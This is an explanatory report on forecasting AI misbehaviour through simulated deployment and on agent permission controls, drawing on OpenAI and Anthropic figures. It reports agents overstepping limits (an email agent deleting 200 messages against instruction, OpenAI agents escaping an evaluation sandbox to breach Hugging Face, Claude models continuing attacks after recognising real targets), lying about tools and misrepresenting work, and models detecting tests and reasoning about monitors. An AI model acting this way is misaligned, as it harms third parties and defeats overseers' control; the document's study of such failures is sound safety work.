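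The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the categories that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%), and the hard prompts did so for 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had broken the rules on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about 84% of changes this large. Its lead in the shared categories is smaller when small changes are included, with 20 of 27 directions correct against 16 for the hard prompts.

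Predicting the rates themselves is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts and outcomes correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, so any method that separates common categories from rare ones will achieve a high correlation.

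These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
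| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's greatest success is its forecast for lying about tools, because the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. Its worst failure is calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Assuming no change in the calculator hacking rate would also have given too low a figure, but only by a factor of about three.

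### No overall gain over assuming no change

Williams and colleagues had announced in advance that they would score each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *k* of *n* real replies, the score is

*L* = −[*k* · log *p* + (*n* − *k*) · log(1 − *p*)] / *n*,

and lower is better. On this score, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it is better).

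The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation's poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking would alone have put it further behind the other method than it finished, but its good forecast for lying about tools offset much of that loss. The two methods performed almost equally in the other 17 categories.

The simulation did better in categories whose rates changed more. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer than the old rate in 8. Among the 9 that changed less, it was closer in 3, as expected when the old rate is already nearly right. Developers don't know beforehand which categories will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it works. It is more useful for warning that a rate is about to change than for estimating the new rate.

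Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts. The team could not have fitted these to the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The March forecasts were early enough, but they did not significantly beat either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

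After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and both mistakes had favoured the simulation. After they corrected these, the simulation's forecasts were still better than those from hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer call that result confirmatory.

In hindsight, the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have detected calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. The researchers know of no other significant new misbehaviour in these ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one known success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that. Behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages need other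 methods, because OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure them.

### Errors from the replay and errors from changed usage

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users start asking for different things. Suppose a shop replays November's complaints with a new agent to forecast how the agent will behave in January. The forecast could be wrong because order lookups sometimes time out in the real product but never in the replay, or because parcels broken in the Christmas rush lead to new kinds of complaint.

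Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. The users' requests then match those in real use, and only the environment differs. With *F* for the original forecast, *S* for the rate in the second replay and *R* for the real rate, the total error splits into

*F* / *R* = (*F* / *S*) × (*S* / *R*).

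The first factor reflects changed usage and the second reflects the environment, and the two can offset each other. If changed usage alone would make a forecast double the correct value and the environment alone would make it half of it, the forecast looks perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed replies differently from the real product, and they have since changed it. This is fairly encouraging for the method, because a developer can fix its own software but cannot control what users ask.

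OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later family of models, gives figures for a revised version of the simulation. When GPT-5.5 answered messages from its own past conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. These figures measure only the effect of the environment, because both sides of the comparison use the same conversations.

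OpenAI had published ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, but by July it had revised the simulation so much that it considered a fair check of them infeasible. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release in these publications whose forecasts OpenAI made blind and then compared with outcomes. A developer that wants a track record has to keep the old versions of its simulation and graders running until it can compare the forecasts with outcomes, even after building better ones.

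OpenAI simulated replies to the same past messages from both GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, and GPT-5.5, so errors that affect both models equally cancel out. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that the new model would misrepresent its completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI tested many categories at a lenient threshold (a 10% chance of a false alarm in each) without correcting for the number of categories, so one or two of the predicted changes may be noise.

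Changes in how people use the model may become the larger problem as the environment improves. In a typical category, the weekly rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to replay the most recent conversations available.

New abilities are harder to account for, because past conversations contain no requests that only the new model can handle. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about models with such abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had to pause limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks, because it failed in novel ways that existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI's summary does not specify which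 tests those were, so the case doesn't count directly against deployment simulation. But it does show that longer tasks can expose failures that earlier evaluations miss.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It could undermine any benchmark that gives an agent invented tasks and simulated tools.

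Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They gave a fresh copy of the model a complete record and asked whether the record came from real use or a test. They also had two monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One looked for statements that the model's alignment was being tested, and the other looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how overseers will grade or monitor the model.

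| Source of the record | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 98.9–100% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% |

The ordinary tests ranged from mathematics problems and coding benchmarks to scenarios designed to elicit scheming. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of them as tests, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

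The reasoning monitors showed similar gaps. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that somebody was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of test cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Replayed conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures.

The result for the direct question shows only that GPT-5.2 can recognise ordinary tests when asked. The monitors' results are better evidence that it considers whether it is being tested even when nobody asks. The monitors also flagged this reasoning as influencing its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays, but that doesn't establish how much safer the reasoning made it look.

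The comparison also somewhat favoured the replay, because GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. In a real forecast, an older model would have written them, and the new model might detect the change of style.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. An agent's next turn also depends on the files, databases and websites that its tool calls read or change. Running those calls on live systems could cause the damage that developers want to forecast, and it is often impossible to rebuild every system as it was during the original session.

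Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, as in ToolEmu, but gave it far more information. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, drawn at random from the sessions for which they had the complete code. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original sessions. In the replay, GPT-5.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

The simulator had four aids:

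- It could read the original session. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as the earlier agent, it could get the same reply, including any temporary error.
- It had a copy of the code from the time of the session, in a container where it could run commands. It could report what a command did instead of guessing.
- It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions to learn what a given tool's replies look like.
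- It had read-only access to network services, so it could look up real information without changing anything.

In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues found that models rarely predicted the full effect of a call that changed several things. With a copy of the code, the simulator can run many of these calls instead of predicting their effects. It still has to invent the result when a call would change something outside the container, such as a shared database or a payment system.

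To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of records, one real and one replayed, that continued from the same point, and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the replay for the real record in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the gains appeared to be additive.

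A near-even result means this judge could not tell the records apart, but a better judge might. OpenAI later repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that stronger model as the judge. The new judge mistook the replay for the real record in 42% of pairs. The agent and the sessions had also changed, so the stronger judge may not be the only reason for the drop.

A replay can look real and still give a wrong forecast. Yang and colleagues found that temporary tool errors make agents more likely to choose more powerful tools than they need, and Williams and colleagues say that unexpected failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulator that replaced such errors with plausible successes could convince any judge that the replay was real, but it would remove the situations in which agents misbehave. The record of the original session helps to reproduce these errors, but it becomes less useful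 when the new agent takes a different route. In those cases, the old agent's behaviour is also least informative about how the new one will behave.

### Whether anyone checked the agent forecasts

In one check that went beyond appearance, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with those in the real sessions. According to OpenAI, the rates matched "just about, within error bars". This suggests that the simulated tools did not greatly distort the agent's behaviour. The check did not test a forecast, because it used the same agent and tasks as the real sessions.

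OpenAI published its forecast for GPT-5.5 in the model's system card in April 2026. It graded each replayed turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, almost entirely at low severity, with level 3 at 0.01% for both models. If the sample was about as large as the 120,000 sessions in the later paper, 0.01% is roughly a dozen cases per model, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

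OpenAI does not appear to have compared this forecast with what GPT-5.5 agents did after release. Williams and colleagues report the GPT-5.5 agent rates only as predictions. The GPT-5.6 system card explains why OpenAI could not check the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5, and its section on coding agents does not mention any check of the agent forecast.

The closest thing to a checked agent forecast is the one for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation predicted that the model would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and when OpenAI monitored the model's real use inside the company, it saw "increases of similar magnitude". In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

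This agreement supports the method, but the evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the actual rates beside the predicted ones instead of only describing the agreement in words. Some of the replayed sessions also came from employees who were already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on an older model's sessions.

The grader's accuracy is another source of doubt. In tests on 21 real records that people had rated at level 3, the grader gave that rating 97.6% of the time. But when OpenAI removed a category's description from the grader's instructions, to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the grader rated fewer than half of the level 3 cases at 3. It still rated 95% of them at 2 or higher, but reviewers of flagged records mainly look at levels 3 and 4.

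OpenAI has kept using the method for agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also says that Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. If the grader still relies on that reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, flags could have fallen partly because misbehaviour has become harder to detect. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at staying within its authority.

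### A version with public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat these studies with OpenAI's private records, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and users got free access in return for letting researchers publish them. To test WildChat as a substitute, OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of its conversations with recent models and compared the results with real ChatGPT rates.

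Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private data, but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replay at about its real rate, even though the models in the original conversations did not do this.

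Individual forecasts can be much further off than the average. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

Outside evaluators usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a grader that cannot read a model's doubts has trouble telling that the model hid them.

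WildChat is a poor basis for forecasting how agents will behave. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Even these errors were measured against real rates from ChatGPT, where few conversations involve long work with tools. An evaluator of coding agents would need a public collection of agent sessions that includes the files and tool outputs.

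Public data also allows comparisons between companies, which cannot share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Petri is meant to test for rarer and more serious failures, so the agreement may mean that a model's everyday replies indicate how safe it is in general. Alternatively, both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll do not settle which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models.

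OpenAI did all of this work, including the test of the public version. Another group could replay WildChat with the same models to check whether it gets similar rates, but it would need the developer's figures to check whether those rates match real use. OpenAI has published a table of forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, but no similar table for agents.

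## Records from agents in everyday use

How much harm an agent does depends partly on which limits its users leave on. Claude Code lets people loosen most of its limits, and Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about how people use that option. Nearly all of the figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

### What users did with a strict default

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it changed a file or ran most shell commands. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, compared with the 93% it had reported in March. When Claude presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

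The 39% shows that the same users will object when they get a readable proposal before the work begins. The difference doesn't prove that they approve commands carelessly, since most commands are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Many users also got rid of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Some 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed every command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad in practice. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with an almost unlimited rule was either about 48% or about 24%. Anthropic says this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

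A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all permission checks. Some of these sessions may have been safe because they ran in isolated containers or virtual machines, where a sandbox limits the damage. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only in those environments, but Anthropic does not report how many users followed that advice. Bypass mode also keeps a few limits, including any user-written rules that forbid a command and a prompt before commands that would delete critical folders.

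People who tire of permission prompts could use a sandbox instead, but Anthropic acknowledges that this takes more work. Users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, while bypass mode needs no maintenance. Tasks that need the network or the host computer also break the sandbox's isolation.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

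Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

Most user interruptions do not seem to be about safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. A few of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the list has no separate category for stopping a dangerous action.

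Interrupting also works only if someone is watching, and it does not undo what the agent has already done. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is long enough to delete a database. The longest turns (99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people are likely to watch every command for that long.

The effect of experience itself is uncertain. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. Some newcomers may also have kept manual approval only because it was the default.

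### Why a strict default can protect less

The protection a limit gives depends on how often people keep it as well as on how well it works:

share of harm stopped = (share of risky actions still subject to the limit) × (share of those that the limit stops).

Suppose the shop asks an employee to approve every refund, and the employee catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the employee gets so tired of the prompts that a quarter of refunds go through with approvals switched off, the shop stops only 60% of wrong refunds. An automatic check that catches 70% would do better if nobody had a reason to turn it off.

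The same calculation gives a rough idea of the protection in Claude Code. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions bypass the prompts, even perfect reviewers would stop only 75% of dangerous actions. The strict default would stop about 10% at the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's paid testers and about 45% at the roughly 60% rate of Yan's participants. Broad allow rules would lower all three figures.

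Whether auto mode does better than manual approval depends on the kind of danger. Auto mode stopped 83% of the real overreach in Anthropic's test set, so it would do better there even if a quarter of sessions bypassed it. But it stopped only 19% of unsafe actions in the tests by Ji and colleagues, where requests left the target unclear. For such requests, reviewers as attentive as Yan's participants would protect users better, despite the bypassed sessions. The comparison is approximate because these rates come from different tests with different actions.

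Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, so a user who switches to it from manual approval also regains a check on commands that previously ran without one.

Some companies combine automatic review with stricter limits on a few actions. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three Anthropic customers for *Running auto mode in production*. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use auto mode but forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health set it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. When he works on live infrastructure, an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, turns off auto mode and checks each tool call himself. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they are examples of sensible use, not evidence of how most companies behave.

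### Serious harm in flagged sessions

To compare the two modes in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An action that the user had not explicitly asked for did serious harm (7 or more on Anthropic's ten-point scale) in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

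Unlike Anthropic's paid testers, these users had their own work at stake. But the comparison has several weaknesses, some of which could bias it in favour of auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work. The Gusto engineer does this, as Anthropic advises. An agent can do serious harm such as deleting rows from a live database only in a session with access to one. If manual sessions had such access more often, they would contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally good at preventing it. This explanation is less complete because the gap also appears at lower severities, though riskier work could produce more minor harm too.

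Anthropic also counted harm only among flagged sessions, so the result depends on how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each did serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This would produce the published difference even though the modes were equally safe. The systems could flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, they treated a blocked command as a warning sign. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions behind the percentages.

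The grading could also favour auto mode. A grading model could make the reviewer's most common mistake and misread what the user had authorised. It would then classify actions that auto mode had missed as requested and leave them out of the count, which would make auto mode look better than it was. Grades from people who did not know which mode each session had used would be more convincing.

Finally, Anthropic included only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. The rates may not apply to companies that keep their code private, though the restriction does not necessarily bias the comparison.

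The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm, but it is some evidence that auto mode was not much more dangerous than manual approval as people actually used it. It provides little evidence about the best manual reviewers, because the manual group presumably included many people who approved nearly everything.

Counting blocked actions doesn't show how many of them were dangerous. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May contained at least one blocked action, and both Anthropic and Vorwerck present this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, so a session with 26 reviewed calls would have a 10% chance of at least one block even if the agent never did anything dangerous. To find out how many blocks were justified, Gusto would have to check what the blocked commands would have done.

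### More output, but an uncertain cause

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but it does not explain how it made the comparison. Auto mode was optional on these plans, so its users may have been more productive already. For example, programmers with large, well-defined tasks have the most to gain from an agent that runs unattended, and they may submit many changes whichever mode they use.

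A count of pull requests also leaves out their size and quality. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers often miss hidden defects in an agent's code. If auto mode leads to more code without more time to inspect it, repairs may later offset some of the gain.

Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. This follows almost directly from the feature's design, which removes approval prompts. The longer interval matters to people who want to leave agents running overnight, such as a Nuro engineer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. But it does not measure how much more useful work the agent completes.

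Assigning the mode at random would give a better estimate. The change of default in August is a reasonable substitute, because it moved many Team users to auto mode while Enterprise users still had to opt in. Researchers could compare how output changed in the two groups over the same weeks. Permanent differences between the groups would cancel out, but the estimate would still assume that output in both groups would have followed the same trend without the change. The same method could estimate the effect on serious harm if researchers sampled all sessions, not only flagged ones.

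### Limits on other agents

Programmers can test an agent's code and restore earlier versions, so their habits may not carry over to other work. Anthropic also analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Claude. It estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% were irreversible.

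Claude classified each call from its context. Manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. But customers may also have safeguards that Anthropic cannot observe. The 0.8% is a share of calls, and amounts to one irreversible action in every 125. A long task can need hundreds of calls, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher.

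People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so human supervision tends to decrease where agents have the most opportunities to make mistakes. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These requests depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, so they cannot replace an enforced limit.

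Companies seem to let many of their agents work only briefly before a person steps in. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* describes a survey of 306 practitioners by researchers at several universities and companies. About 68% of the agents in production took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Someone supervising an agent with such a short task has less to follow than someone supervising a coding agent that runs for an hour.

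The public has no usage data for most commercial agents and little information about the limits on what they can do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public documentation on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025.

| Publicly documented feature | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one guardrail | 21 |
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
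| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent, not just its model | 4 |
| Safety tests by an outside party | 3 |

Products differed in when they required approval. Three command-line agents asked for it before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet browser did not ask for such approvals once it had started a task. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents, required approval by default, but agents triggered by an event could run without it.

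Seven of the 13 business platforms let customers set up guardrails but documented no sandbox. A shop using one of them would have to choose its own limits and could not assume the platform would contain the damage from a bad choice.

Agents may have safeguards that their developers have not documented. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four developers gave substantive comments. But customers face the same lack of information when choosing a product. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, so the detailed evidence about it may reflect its developer's unusual openness more than any unusual risk.

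### The move to automatic review

Within a year, Claude Code went from asking users about most actions to reviewing them automatically. When auto mode launched in March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview for Team customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. It also stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the extra tokens the automatic review uses, which removed one reason to switch it off.

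Users who had set their own default kept it, though some received a one-time invitation to switch. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first. According to Anthropic, sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards, unless other settings override it. Version numbers and dates in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* place that release between late August and mid-November.

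OpenAI's Codex also has a model-based reviewer, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tried it. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro had started building a similar tool that sent each action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person on Slack.

The new default changes who uses automatic review. The people in the flagged-session comparison had chosen auto mode, but many later users will have it only because they never changed the setting. People who used to click through every prompt will probably be better protected, and careful reviewers can switch back at any time. The share of sessions that still start in bypass mode will also matter, because the argument for a looser default depends on people keeping it.

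In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and Team plans. Its published safety data on the mode cover only Claude Code, where version control can restore many of the files an agent damages. An assistant that sends emails or makes purchases has no equivalent way to undo its actions, so error rates measured on code may poorly predict the harm it causes.

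## Incident reports: which limits were missing or failed

Usage records describe how people set an agent's limits but rarely why a limit failed. Incident reports often do, and a single one can prove that a kind of failure happens. No number of them can establish how often it happens, because

published incidents = actual incidents × share that somebody detects × share of those that somebody discloses,

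and nobody knows either share. Both are probably lowest for near misses, which leave no damage to notice and give companies little reason to publish. A rise in published incidents could mean that agents do more harm, or only that companies have started to look for it.

### Damage during ordinary work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that Yue messaged it to stop, but she could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Stopping it there limited the loss but did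 not restore the deleted emails.

The agent seems to have lost the instruction rather than overridden it. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, in which software shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary. Dataconomy also reports that the large inbox triggered a process that removed Yue's constraint. A model better at following instructions would not have helped, because no model can follow an instruction that has dropped out of its prompt. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions without interfering with the task, since Yue had asked only for suggestions.

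Her messages from the phone had the same weakness as the original instruction, because they were more text for the model to act on. A stop control needs to end the agent's process or withdraw its access to the mailbox, whatever the model is doing at the time.

Yue had also tested the agent first, and it behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes inbox. But that inbox was smaller than her real one and apparently never triggered the process that removed her constraint. The test showed how the agent handled a small inbox, but because it didn't reproduce the size of the real one, it gave almost no evidence of how the agent would behave there.

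All of these accounts trace back to Yue's own posts, so the number of articles does little to confirm what happened. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an entry in an international database of AI incidents, with an AI-generated summary of the case. Incident counts from such databases largely reflect what the press chose to cover.

In another case at Meta, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. Bonifield (2026) reports that the agent also posted a public reply on its own, and that its advice was wrong. Someone acted on the advice, which gave Meta employees unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. A Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled".

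The engineer had asked for an analysis, but evidently no enforced limit stopped the agent from posting. An approval step before each post might have helped if the engineer had spotted the error. Meta said the agent ran in a secure development environment, but a sandbox does not restrict what people do with an agent's advice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The other well-documented incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which developers measure how well a model can break into computer systems. The targets are supposed to be simulated. Developers often switch off the safeguards that apply to customers' use, to see what the model can do without them.

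In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of such an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

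OpenAI's account identifies failures in four kinds of control:

- **Isolation.** The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that did. That service had flaws that nobody knew about. Agents that should have worked separately also used it to exchange messages.
- **Action review.** OpenAI had not applied the protections of its public products, including its model-based reviewer and safety classifiers.
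- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors read the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.
- **Escalation.** An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant they were.

The last failure was in how OpenAI handled warnings, and it made the company's existing detection much less useful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to the agents on 20 July, a day after one of its own security alerts.

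The tasks also contributed to the incident. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Persistence only wasted money in the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, but it was dangerous here because the agents could get out of the sandbox. An unsolvable task is therefore a hazard if the agent has no accepted way to report that it is stuck.

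### One testing partner and three developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the machines had ordinary internet access. The models therefore did not have to defeat any isolation, unlike OpenAI's agents. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet.

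| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's infrastructure | Suspected it early, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
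| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

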